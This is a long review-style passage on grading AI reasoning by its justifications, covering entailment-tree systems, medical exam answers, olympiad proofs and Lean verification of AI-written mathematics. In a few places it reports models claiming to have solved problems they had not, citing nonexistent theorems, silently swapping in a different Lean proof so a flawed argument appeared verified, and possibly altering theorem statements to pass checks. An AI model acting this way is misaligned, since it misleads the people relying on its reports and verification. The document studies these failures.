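*METGEN* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides the job among several smaller models. One handles substitution. For example, given that the mass of a planet causes its gravity and that Earth is a planet, it concludes that the mass of Earth causes Earth's gravity. Another joins two facts into one, and a third applies if–then rules. These three kinds of inference cover over 90% of the steps in EntailmentBank. A separate controller picks promising pairs of facts, passes them to the right model and keeps the results that seem to help prove the hypothesis. METGEN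 can also work backwards, from the hypothesis and one fact to the missing premise. It outperformed the previous best model on EntailmentBank with 9% as many parameters, and its steps were more reliable in manual checks.

These generators all start from a correct answer, but a system taking an exam also has to find the answer. *An Entailment Tree Generation Approach for Multimodal Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2024) builds a tree with a placeholder at the root and fills in the answer afterwards. Entailer (2022) tries to prove every option and picks the one with the best proof.

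### Entailer

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, trained one model to write premises that might support a hypothesis, to score from 0 to 1 how likely a statement is to be true, and to score how likely a conclusion is to follow from given premises. The training data included the EntailmentBank trees and some deliberately bad proofs, such as one concluding that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. Crowdworkers marked which premises and inferences in the bad proofs were wrong.

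Suppose a question asks which of two things conducts electricity, (A) a suit of armour or (B) a diamond. With invented scores, the program would work like this:

1. **Write the hypotheses.** "A suit of armour conducts electricity" and "A diamond conducts electricity."
2. **Score them directly.** The model gives the armour 0.60 and the diamond 0.65. If it had to answer now, it would choose the diamond, which is wrong.
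3. **Write premises.** For the armour, it produces several sets of premises. One is "A suit of armour is made of metal" and "Metals conduct electricity."
4. **Score the proof.** The premises get 0.80 and 0.98, and the inference from them gets 0.95. The proof score is the product, 0.80 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.74. The program keeps the set with the highest score.
5. **Try to prove the premises.** The model supports the first premise with "A suit of armour is made of steel" (0.95) and "Steel is a metal" (0.99), and the inference gets 0.99. The product is 0.93, which beats the direct score of 0.80, so the program keeps this extra layer. Its best proof that metals conduct electricity scores 0.88, below the direct score of 0.98, so that premise stays as a leaf.
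6. **Update the score above.** The armour's proof score rises to 0.93 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.87.
7. **Choose the answer.** The best proof for the diamond is that it is made of carbon (0.99) and that carbon conducts electricity (0.55), with 0.90 for the inference, which gives 0.49. The program answers A.

In symbols, the proof score of a hypothesis H with premises p₁, p₂ and so on is

proof(H) = entail(p₁, p₂, … → H) × s(p₁) × s(p₂) × …

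where s(p) is the higher of the premise's direct score and its own proof score. Since every factor is at most 1, long proofs tend to score low. Ten factors of 0.95 multiply to only 0.60. An extra layer survives only if it replaces a doubtful statement with ones the model scores much more highly.

Tafjord and colleagues tested the program on two sets of multiple-choice questions that mostly need several facts combined. On OpenBookQA it got 75.2% right both by proof and by direct score. On QuaRTz it got 75.4% by proof and 74.1% by direct score, not a significant difference. Requiring a proof therefore did not reduce accuracy, although it took about six minutes a question.

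On 51 of the 500 OpenBookQA questions, the direct answer was right but the proof led to a wrong one. Since the totals match, proofs must have corrected about as many wrong direct answers. The requirement therefore changed whether the system was right on roughly a fifth of the questions, but answer-only scoring would show no effect.

Tafjord and colleagues sorted the 51 failures by cause. A third came from a false premise, such as that plants in a desert grow closer together to conserve water. Nearly half came from bad reasoning, often a premise that just restated the hypothesis. The rest came from faulty questions. In a few failures, the premises and reasoning both looked fine, but the hypothesis was about an exception to the rule. One proof said that seeds are often found inside fruits and a strawberry is a fruit, so seeds are often found inside a strawberry. The diamond's proof could go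 wrong in the same way, because carbon does conduct electricity in the form of graphite. If the model had scored that premise at 0.99 instead of 0.55, the proof would have reached 0.88 and won.

Six people from the researchers' own institute compared 100 of Entailer's explanations with explanations from Macaw, an earlier question-answering system. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's explanations and 34% of Macaw's. They judged about 90% of Entailer's premises correct, and preferred its explanations 57% of the time, against 23% for Macaw's. However, the comparison covered only one-step proofs of correct answers, so it doesn't show how convincing people would have found proofs of wrong answers.

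Tafjord and colleagues call the proofs faithful because the program always picks the answer with the best proof. This is true of the program's choice between the options but not of the scores, since the tree shows that the model gave "Metals conduct electricity" a 0.98 without showing why. They also call the proofs truthful, meaning that the model itself rates every statement in them as true, though it can rate a false statement as true.

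### TreeWise and the standard for a good step

Entailer uses the same model to propose steps and to check them, so more accurate checking should produce better trees. But training or testing a model to check steps requires examples that people have labelled valid or invalid, and people disagree about the labels. Annotators who judged Entailer's steps with brief instructions agreed 70% of the time.

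Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, wrote a stricter rubric. They borrowed from informal logic, a branch of philosophy that studies everyday arguments. Annotators score each step from 1 to 5 on these points:

- **Relevance:** would it make a difference to the conclusion if this premise were true?
- **Acceptability:** is the premise true?
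- **Redundancy:** do the other premises already cover it?
- **Sufficiency:** do the premises together give enough reason to believe the conclusion?

Annotators score sufficiency based on the other three, following over 30 written conditions. A step passes if its sufficiency is 4 or 5, which allows a small gap that wouldn't bother an ordinary reader.

One of their examples explains why the Grand Canyon became so wide. The correct answer is erosion. The premises are that changes in the canyon's landscape include becoming wider, that erosion can change a landscape, and that the canyon is a landscape. All three are true, but none connects erosion with width, so the step got a 2.

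Four of the researchers applied the rubric to about 1,000 steps that GPT-4 and ChatGPT had written. Some were for science questions and others were for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers agreed 79% of the time before discussing their differences. Only 27% of the steps passed, and almost half had an irrelevant premise. On the science questions, where they also checked the facts, no step supporting a wrong answer passed. That is a good sign for the rubric, because a valid step from true premises can't lead to a false conclusion.

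They built TreeWise around this standard. For each hypothesis, the program retrieves passages from a source such as Wikipedia and checks whether one of them supports the hypothesis directly. If not, a language model proposes several sets of premises, smaller models filter out the bad ones, and the program repeats the process for each remaining premise. It stops when a passage supports every leaf or it has used up its search budget. Readers can look up the passages that support a TreeWise tree's leaves, whereas Entailer accepts a leaf based only on its model's own score.

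GPT-4 was too slow and expensive to act as the filter, so the researchers had it label tens of thousands of steps under the rubric and trained smaller models on those labels. With these filters, TreeWise answered 79.2% of the EntailmentBank test questions correctly using WorldTree's facts, up from 72.8% with ordinary filters. Using Wikipedia, it answered 73.2% correctly, up from 69.0%. Its trees also scored about three or four points higher on a scale that rates each tree by its weakest step. But GPT-4 gave those scores, and the filters were trained to imitate GPT-4, so some of that gain may reflect closer agreement with GPT-4 rather than better trees.

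The researchers' own labels are a better test of the filters. On science questions, 68% of the steps that the best filter accepted were ones the annotators had also judged valid. It also rejected 43% of the valid steps. GPT-4 rejected only 10% of the valid steps, but 45% of the steps it accepted were invalid. TreeWise runs several filters in turn, which should help, but a tree is valid only if every step is. If each accepted step had a 68% chance of being valid, independently of the others, all the steps in a three-step tree would be valid 31% of the time.

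Tafjord and colleagues point out that such "proofs" lack the guarantees of formal proofs. Automatically translating the sentences into logic is one way to make the checking stricter. *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* (2025) uses single steps from EntailmentBank to test whether a conclusion still follows after translation.

### Medical questions

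Most of this evidence comes from school science, where a few general principles explain many answers. *From Models to Microtheories* (Weir, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam.

One question describes a woman with chronic upper abdominal pain, weight loss and pale, fatty stools. She has had nine or ten alcoholic drinks a day for 25 years. A blood test for coeliac disease is negative. The candidate has to say what further tests will most likely show, and the answer is calcium deposits in the pancreas. A language model produced this derivation:

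1. Heavy drinking can lead to pancreatitis and malabsorption, and weight loss can be a sign of malabsorption. So drinking may have caused both in this patient.
2. Loose, foul-smelling stools can be a sign of malabsorption. So hers are probably due to malabsorption caused by pancreatitis.
3. Calcium deposits in the pancreas can be a sign of chronic pancreatitis. So further tests will most likely show them.

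The answer is right and the premises are reasonable, but the steps are weak. They turn "can" into "probably" and then into "most likely". The last step is also invalid, because deposits can be a sign of pancreatitis even if most patients with pancreatitis don't have them. Choosing the most likely finding requires comparing the options, but the tree supports one option without ruling out the others. The model had listed the fact that a negative blood test excludes coeliac disease, which eliminates one of them, but didn't use it.

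The researchers discarded derivations like this one and kept the general facts. They pooled the facts from hundreds of questions and picked out the most reusable ones, which they call a microtheory of the topic. Then they used TreeWise to search for trees connecting the correct answers to these facts and a larger body of text. On the training questions, it found trees for nearly nine in ten answers in both science and medicine.

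The facts themselves transferred less well. A microtheory of 1,000 facts had at least one highly relevant fact for about 90% of the science questions, but only 70% of the medical ones. (GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, judged the relevance.) The researchers estimate that reaching 90% would take about 940 training questions in science and 8,950 in medicine. Medical questions often depend on details, such as the symptoms of one rare disease, that help with very few other questions.

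Finding a tree for the right answer is also a weak test, since a system may find one for a wrong answer too. The science results suggest that this happens often. With Wikipedia and the full pool of facts, the program found trees for 92% of the correct answers on the test questions, but it got 78% right when it had to choose between the options. If the two runs are comparable, then on at least 14% of the questions it could derive the right answer but chose a wrong one. The researchers tested accuracy only on science questions, so no such comparison is possible for medicine. Two senior medical students rated the selected medical facts as more useful for the exam than facts drawn at random, but they rated the facts one at a time and didn't rate any trees.

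*Iterative Tree Analysis for Medical Critics* (2025) uses trees to check existing medical text. The method splits a statement into claims small enough to look up, such as the name of a drug or a link between a cause and a symptom, and searches for evidence on each. Then it works back up the tree and marks each claim as accepted, rejected or unsubstantiated. The "unsubstantiated" label would fit the final step of the pancreatic derivation, which is neither clearly false nor adequately supported. But a language model also makes these decisions, so they need the same checking as the steps that pass TreeWise's filters.

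## Mathematical proofs marked by experts or checked by computer

Mathematics allows the clearest comparison between marking an answer and marking its justification. Many problems have a short final answer, and examiners can also ask for a proof of it. Each step of a proof must follow with certainty from earlier ones, so markers are less likely to disagree about a proof than about the reasons for a medical diagnosis.

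An answer can be far easier to find than its proof. Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a competition for the country's strongest school students, asks for all positive integers k such that

[C(n,0)ᵏ + C(n,1)ᵏ + … + C(n,n)ᵏ] / (n + 1)

is an integer for every positive integer n. Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n = 2 the terms are 1, 2ᵏ and 1, so the expression is (2ᵏ + 2)/3. This is an integer when k is even but not when k is odd, so every odd k fails. A few trials with other values of n suggest that every even k works. "All even k" therefore takes a few minutes to guess, and it is right. Nearly all the difficulty is in proving that every even k works for every n, and answer-only scoring ignores that part.

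### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave the six USAMO problems to leading language models within hours of their publication in March, too soon for the models to have memorised solutions. Each model attempted every problem four times and was told to include every step. All four judges had been on a national olympiad team or reached the final stage of selection for one. The organisers publish no marking scheme, so the judges wrote their own from solutions they had verified. Two judges independently marked each solution out of seven points. On Problem 1, about the digits of a large power, a solution earned one point for a formula for each digit, three for rewriting it in a form that is easy to bound, two for the bound and one for finishing the argument.

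The team later added models that came out after the competition. These are the average scores:

| Model | Problem 1 (of 7) | Problem 4 (of 7) | All six (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | 7.0 | 5.3 | 12.6 (30%) |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10.3 (25%) |
| OpenAI's o3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 9.1 (22%) |
| OpenAI's o4-mini | 6.3 | 1.8 | 8.0 (19%) |
| Highest among the other seven | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 (4.8%) |

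Gemini's 25% is the best result for a model released before the problems were. The other three models in the top four came out later and may have been trained on the problems. The judges marked all four models after the first round, when the solutions were no longer fully anonymous. Even so, the four models earned nearly all their points on the two easiest problems.

The judges recorded the first error in each failed solution, and flawed logic was the most common kind. On Problem 2, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 proved a claim for one index and then used it for all of them. OpenAI's o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them trivial. In all four of its attempts at Problem 6, Gemini cited theorems that, as far as the judges could tell, do not exist. Models also noticed patterns in small cases and asserted that they held in general, much as the Halo systems had offered one worked case as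 proof of a principle. This often earns marks in competitions that mark only numerical answers.

Petrov and colleagues trace one odd error to outcome supervision. Developers teach models to put the final answer in a box so that training software can find it, and the models kept boxing answers when nobody had asked for one. On Problem 5, a model called QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition but boxed only the number 2, so it would have failed a check of its final answer. Its proof also scored zero, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on that problem.

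Human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem. The models almost always claimed to have solved it, though o3 did not in two attempts at Problem 2. A reader therefore couldn't use a model's confidence to decide which proofs to check.

### Gold-medal scores and research problems

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had earned 35 of the 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the model solved five of the six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each, without internet access or code. OpenAI ran the test and set its conditions, but three former IMO medallists independently marked the proofs by the standards for human contestants.

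That is 83% of the points, four months after the best score on the USAMO was 25%. Differences in the problems and markers are unlikely to explain so large a jump. However, the gold-medal model was not publicly available, and the models that were available were much weaker. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts mark 435 proofs by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 to test automated graders. Even the strongest models scored six or seven points on fewer than 30% of the problems.

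By 2026 developers were trying their models on research problems. These are harder to mark than olympiad problems, because a research proof may have only a handful of competent readers in the world, whereas an olympiad judge can compare a solution with several known ones and finish in an hour or so. First Proof, a challenge from leading mathematicians, consists of ten research problems in specialised fields, at least a couple of which had been open for years before their setters solved them. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at all ten and acknowledged that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

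### Answers and proofs to the same problems

The USAMO scores show that the models were bad at proofs, but they don't measure the gap between the models' performance on answers and on proofs. The same models had matched top human contestants in numerical competitions, but those problems were different and easier. To measure the gap, researchers have to mark answers and proofs for the same problems.

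For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had models solve 112 problems from MathArena, a benchmark that scores final answers. They kept only solutions with a correct final answer, and had models try again where necessary. Human judges then marked each proof as correct or incorrect, so every proof they rejected was a faulty justification for a right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8% of its final-answer accuracy when a correct proof was also required, while o3 lost almost 30%.

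The marks contain errors too. Thirteen judges marked the whole corpus of 5,062 proofs, with two judges marking about a tenth of them, and the pairs agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge independently makes a mistake with probability p, two judges agree with probability

(1 − p)² + p²

and 90.4% agreement implies that p is about 5%. That is not much smaller than Gemini's 8%. If judges rejected good proofs as often as they accepted bad ones, a rejection rate of 8% would mean that only about 3% of the proofs were really bad. However, most of the disagreements arose because a judge had overlooked an error, so the true figure could also be above 8%. Agreement rates can't reveal errors that both judges missed, either. o3's gap is too large for marking errors to explain.

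Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, found a much larger gap. Their benchmark, IneqMath, has 200 new test problems that olympiad medallists wrote. Each problem turns an inequality into a question with a short answer. One of the practice problems takes positive numbers a, b and c with abc = 1 and asks which relation always holds between these two expressions:

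- (b + c)/√a + (c + a)/√b + (a + b)/√c
- √a + √b + √c + 3

If all three numbers are 1, both expressions equal 6. If a = 4, b = 1 and c = ¼, the first is 14.875 and the second is 6.5. A system that stops here can answer "greater than or equal to" and be right, on the strength of two examples. A proof has to cover every case:

1. For positive x and y, x + y ≥ 2√(xy). So b + c ≥ 2√(bc), and the first fraction is at least 2√(bc/a). The other two have similar bounds, so the first expression is at least 2√(bc/a) + 2√(ca/b) + 2√(ab/c).
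2. The same rule gives √(bc/a) + √(ca/b) ≥ 2√c, and likewise for the other two pairs. Adding all three shows that the first expression is at least 2(√a + √b + √c).
3. Since abc = 1, the sum √a + √b + √c is at least 3. Twice this sum is therefore at least the sum plus 3, which is the second expression.

Sheng and colleagues used five LLM judges to mark the solutions. One checks the final answer, and the others check for reliance on a few examples, gaps in the logic, unjustified rounding and wrong arithmetic. A solution counts as correct overall only if it passes all five checks. Among 29 models, requiring sound steps lowered accuracy by up to 65.5 percentage points. OpenAI's o1 got 8.0% of the problems right overall, and letting it reason for up to eight times as long made no difference. The newer o3 levelled off at around 31%.

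The exact size of these drops depends on the judges. Three of the four flaw judges agreed with human labels on 91% to 96% of practice solutions, but the arithmetic judge agreed on only 71%. Since one adverse verdict fails a solution, the arithmetic judge's mistakes can change the result. The corpus's human judges followed guidelines that allowed small omissions, which may be another reason they found smaller gaps.

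These paired figures all describe models from 2025, so they don't show whether the gap has narrowed since. The rise from o1 to o3 on IneqMath suggests that it was already closing, as does the gold medal. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) offers a further hint. It discards incorrect proofs and ranks 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on the quality of the rest. Two weaker models had so few correct proofs that the researchers scored them separately, which implies that the 13 produced enough to compare. However, *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of how well automated graders mark university-level proofs, describes advanced models as frequently reaching correct answers through shortcuts or invented premises, though it cites a 2025 source for this.

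### How Lean checks a proof

Expert markers overlook errors, which is the main reason to want formal proofs. The program that checks a formal proof is called a proof assistant, and researchers in AI mostly use one called Lean. This short Lean proof shows that if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1:

```
theorem step_up (a b c : Nat) (h1 : a ≤ b) (h2 : b ≤ c) : a ≤ c + 1 := by
  have h3 : a ≤ c := Nat.le_trans h1 h2
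  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le h3
```

The first line states the theorem. It introduces three natural numbers, names the two assumptions h1 and h2, and gives the conclusion after the last colon. The second line derives a ≤ c, names it h3, and justifies it by citing `Nat.le_trans`, a theorem in Lean's library that derives x ≤ z from x ≤ y and y ≤ z. Lean checks that h1 and h2 have that form and that the result is a ≤ c. The third line cites another library theorem to get from a ≤ c to a ≤ c + 1. This matches the stated conclusion, so Lean accepts the proof.

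If the writer swaps h1 and h2 in the second line, Lean reports an error, because b ≤ c and a ≤ b don't connect in that order. A human marker would probably see what the writer meant and let it pass. A writer can type `sorry` in place of a missing step, or add an axiom, which is an assumption without proof, so anyone relying on a Lean proof should check that it contains no `sorry` and no unexpected axioms.

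This strictness can make a system look weaker than it is. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) scores proofs in a simple formal language twice, once strictly and once after small repairs. The repairs raised the best models' scores a great deal but barely changed the others'. Evidently the best models' arguments were sound apart from a few slips, while the weaker models made too many errors to repair.

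In 2025 language models were also much worse at writing formal proofs than ordinary ones. Dekoninck and colleagues compared the two on PutnamBench, a set of problems from the Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing in English, solved four times as many problems as Goedel-Prover-V2, the best system they considered that wrote in Lean. They gave Gemini the final answer whenever a problem had one, because the formal version includes it.

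That changed within a year. In April 2026, *Updates*, a blog by a programmer who checks AI-written Lean code, described the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI as great at Lean (gasstationmanager, 2026). The Lean project runs a public leaderboard of hard problems, most of which already have a proof in ordinary language. A system called Axiom Prover leads it with 264 problems solved. A program verifies every submission, so nobody has to rely on a company to mark its own results.

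### What the check leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the question's author intended. Problem 5 of the USAMO shows how a translation can go wrong. In Lean, dividing one natural number by another rounds down, so 4/3 is 1. If a translator uses this division to write the condition as "the sum divided by n + 1 equals some natural number", every k satisfies it, because the rounded result is always a natural number. Lean would then accept a one-line proof that all positive integers work, although the answer to the original question is the even ones. A correct translation would say that n + 1 divides the sum exactly.

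Such mistakes happen in practice. Reservoir, an index of Lean software, lists a version of miniF2F, a widely used set of formal competition problems, with corrections to the formal statements. *Formal Conjectures*, a project that collects open conjectures, invites contributors to fix what its Reservoir page calls "misformalisations". A faulty statement can inflate a system's score if it is easy to prove, or it can make a problem impossible to solve.

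The remedy is for a person to read the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. gasstationmanager recommends keeping the statements in a separate folder and using a program to confirm that each finished proof establishes exactly the statement there. Otherwise a model could alter the theorem to produce code that Lean accepts. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that, for ten results OpenAI published in August 2026, a reader can check the translation by reading twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. The files were marked "agent-reviewed" at the time, so human peer review had not yet begun.

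Even a correct formal statement does not ensure that the written proof has been checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, tested this with the claim that the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 satisfies p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. The claim is true because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, a false proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead. At x = 0, p is 1 but the false factorisation gives −1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model produced a proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. A user who saw only that the code had passed could conclude that the original proof was correct.

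Bastounis and colleagues attribute this to how models usually produce such code. The model drafts a Lean proof using the written one as a guide, submits it to Lean and revises it until Lean accepts it. No step tests whether the Lean proof still uses the same reasoning as the written one. If the written proof is wrong, the model can only succeed by finding a different proof. As a test of the written proof, a Lean check therefore amounts to scoring only the answer.

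They found the same mismatch in a much more important case. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, and published a paper along with a Lean proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives (rates of change) of one function in terms of those of another. The written version needs four more derivatives of the second function than of the first, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, so the Lean result is weaker and doesn't confirm what the paper claims. The two versions also differ in a bound on a pressure term and in the argument for it.

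None of this shows that the written proof is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim it is. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code represents a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. That would be fine for establishing the theorem, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper still can't rely on the Lean proof to check that lemma.

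The paper also argues that resolving ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than predicting whether any given program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no algorithm can do. This rules out a method that works on every text, but someone can still check one particular paper against its Lean code, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes them as 372 families of results, where a family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. Dividing 372 by 4,000 doesn't give the model's score, because a family isn't the same as a problem and no independent examiner chose the questions. Infobae's *OpenAI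 publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has called on OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and warns that some of the results without a Lean proof may contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

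Seventeen changes in 722 manuscripts is a rate of 2.4%, but this is weak evidence of the true error rate. It counts only errors found in the first days, when most of the manuscripts had probably had few expert readers, if any. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that Lean hasn't checked, which are more than half of the total.

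Formalising an argument in Lean would normally expose a sign error, because Lean rejects false steps. But a model might repair the step in the Lean version and leave the mistake in the manuscript, as GPT-6 Astra did with the polynomial. Readers of the formalised 42% therefore have good reason to believe the main theorems, once someone has checked the formal statements, but less reason to believe every lemma in the manuscript.

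OpenAI consulted an advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study about releasing 722 mathematical manuscripts created by an unreleased AI. The group had asked AI companies in September to provide formal proofs wherever possible. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) adds that the group did not endorse the results. The group also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use.

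### Cost, readability and certainty

Language models now write proofs far faster than people can mark them. DeepSeek's May model produced all 24 of its USAMO solutions for $0.91, but two olympiad-level judges then had to mark each one. Thirteen judges took four weeks to mark the Open Proof Corpus, even though they gave only yes-or-no verdicts and most of the problems were school-level. The average result in OpenAI's October release took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on its ChatGPT Pro service, while a specialist might need days or weeks to read one properly.

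A Lean proof moves most of this work from people to computers. OpenAI said its Navier–Stokes solution took about 88 hours to find and another 17 to formalise and verify. Anyone can then repeat the check without understanding the mathematics. People still have to read the formal statements and, if they care about the written argument, compare it with the code. Bastounis and colleagues call this comparison delicate and highly time-consuming. When they pointed GPT-6 Astra to the right place, it described each of the two Navier–Stokes mismatches within four minutes, but its findings still needed checking by hand.

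Neither kind of marking ensures that a proof is readable. Lean accepts proofs that no human could follow, and the derivative estimate above is only one of a great many lemmas in the Navier–Stokes code. Written proofs vary in readability. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the October manuscripts as AI garbage, and a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee couldn't understand the one about a favourite problem of his. Hector Pasten, at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. Clear writing doesn't show that a proof is correct. In the USAMO trial, the judges praised o3-mini for clear, logical presentation, but it came last with 0.9 points out of 42, while Gemini 2.5 Pro came second despite serious problems with presentation.

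Checking a proof in Lean gives far more certainty than expert marking, but only about the formal statement. Human judges of olympiad proofs make mistakes in perhaps one case in twenty. There is no comparable figure for research mathematics, where proofs are longer and have fewer readers. However, an expert can notice that a theorem is trivial, already known or doesn't answer the question, and can say which idea in the proof is worth keeping.

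The newest claims make both kinds of check more urgent. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous open problem. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be sure it is correct before releasing it. Until the committee releases it, outside mathematicians can neither mark it nor run it through a proof assistant.

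## Correct answers with faulty reasons in medical exams

Language models now get nearly every question right on some medical exams. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (Liu, Okuhara and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the 793 usable questions from the 2019 and 2025 editions of Japan's national medical examination. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97.2% right, OpenAI's GPT-5 96.3%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 96.1% and xAI's Grok-4 95.6%. None of the differences was statistically significant. The models did about as well on the 2025 exam as on the 2019 one. The official answers to the 2025 exam came out after the models' training data ended, so recall of the answer key doesn't explain the scores.

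The markers compared each chosen option with the official key. A doctor and a medical student also read the models' explanations, but only for the 117 wrong answers out of 3,172 responses. Nobody checked the reasons given for the other 3,055. Gemini got 771 questions right and 22 wrong. If more than 3% of its right answers came with a faulty reason, those cases would outnumber its wrong answers, and scoring only the answers would count them all as correct.

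Cues in the wording of the answer options can also raise medical scores. *PersianMedQA* (2025) tested a smaller Gemini model on the four answer options without the question. The model got 35.6% right overall and 46.8% on medical ethics, compared with 25% for random guessing. In ethics questions, options that mention informed consent tend to be right, and options such as withholding information from a patient are nearly always wrong. This doesn't prove that the model relies on such cues when it has the question, but a score alone can't rule that out.

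### Early readings by doctors

Before ChatGPT came out, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) tested InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, on questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Medical Questions?*. One medical expert on the team annotated 50 of the model's chains of thought, noting any success or failure in reasoning, recalling medical knowledge and understanding the question.

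Only 16 of the 50 chains of reasoning reached the right answer. Four of those showed wrong or insufficient knowledge, two had a reasoning error and one misread the question. The same chain could have several faults, so between four and seven of the 16 were flawed, and these numbers are too small to give a reliable rate. Reasoning errors were much more common in the chains that reached wrong answers, appearing in 29 of 34, though 20 of the 34 also had at least one correct step.

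One question is which factor most strongly indicates a poor prognosis for a nine-year-old boy with leukaemia. The correct answer is a chromosome abnormality in his cancer cells. InstructGPT wrote that children generally do better than adults and that the abnormality is linked to a poor prognosis, then discussed the boy's fever and initial symptoms. It ended by writing that all these factors indicated a poor prognosis, and picked the abnormality. This conclusion contradicts the remark about children, and nothing in the explanation ranks the abnormality above the other factors. With two other prompts, the same model picked the boy's age, in one case on the grounds that children under ten relapse much more often.

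*Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test of GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The test used 207 questions from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The researchers asked GPT-4V to describe the image, then give the relevant medical knowledge, then reason step by step. Nine physicians answered the questions in their own specialties, then marked each part of GPT-4V's response as correct, partially correct or incorrect, with the journal's official explanation available.

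GPT-4V got 81.6% of the questions right, compared with 77.8% for the physicians without reference materials and 95.2% with them. But the physicians found flaws in the justifications for 35.5% of its right answers, so GPT-4V gave both a right answer and a flawless justification for only about 53% of the questions. Among the right answers, 27.2% had a flaw in the description of the image, 12.4% in the reasoning and 8.9% in the medical knowledge. In one response, GPT-4V described three CT images when there were two. In another, it gave no good reason for excluding a pupil disorder that looks similar to the correct diagnosis but has a very different cause. Some of the flaws may be slight, since the "partially correct" label covered justifications that missed minor details.

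The physicians who answered more questions correctly also tended to find more flaws (rank correlation 0.917, where 1 means identical rankings). Physicians who scored lower may have missed flaws, in which case the true share of correct answers with faulty reasons is higher than 35.5%. However, each physician marked a different specialty, so some may have found more flaws because GPT-4V was worse at their subject. Nine physicians are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

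Jin and colleagues also collected a second set of marks for 34 internal medicine questions. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.70 for reasoning, 0.56 for knowledge and 0.47 for image descriptions, so the markers agreed least about image descriptions, where flaws were most common.

### Reasons for rejecting each option

Like the Halo answer about nickel hydroxide, GPT-4V's response on the pupil disorder supported the right option without properly ruling out another. This matters to students because, according to a finding cited in *GPT-4 generated answer rationales to multiple choice assessment questions*, those who saw explanations for both right and wrong options scored higher on a re-test than those who saw only the correct answer.

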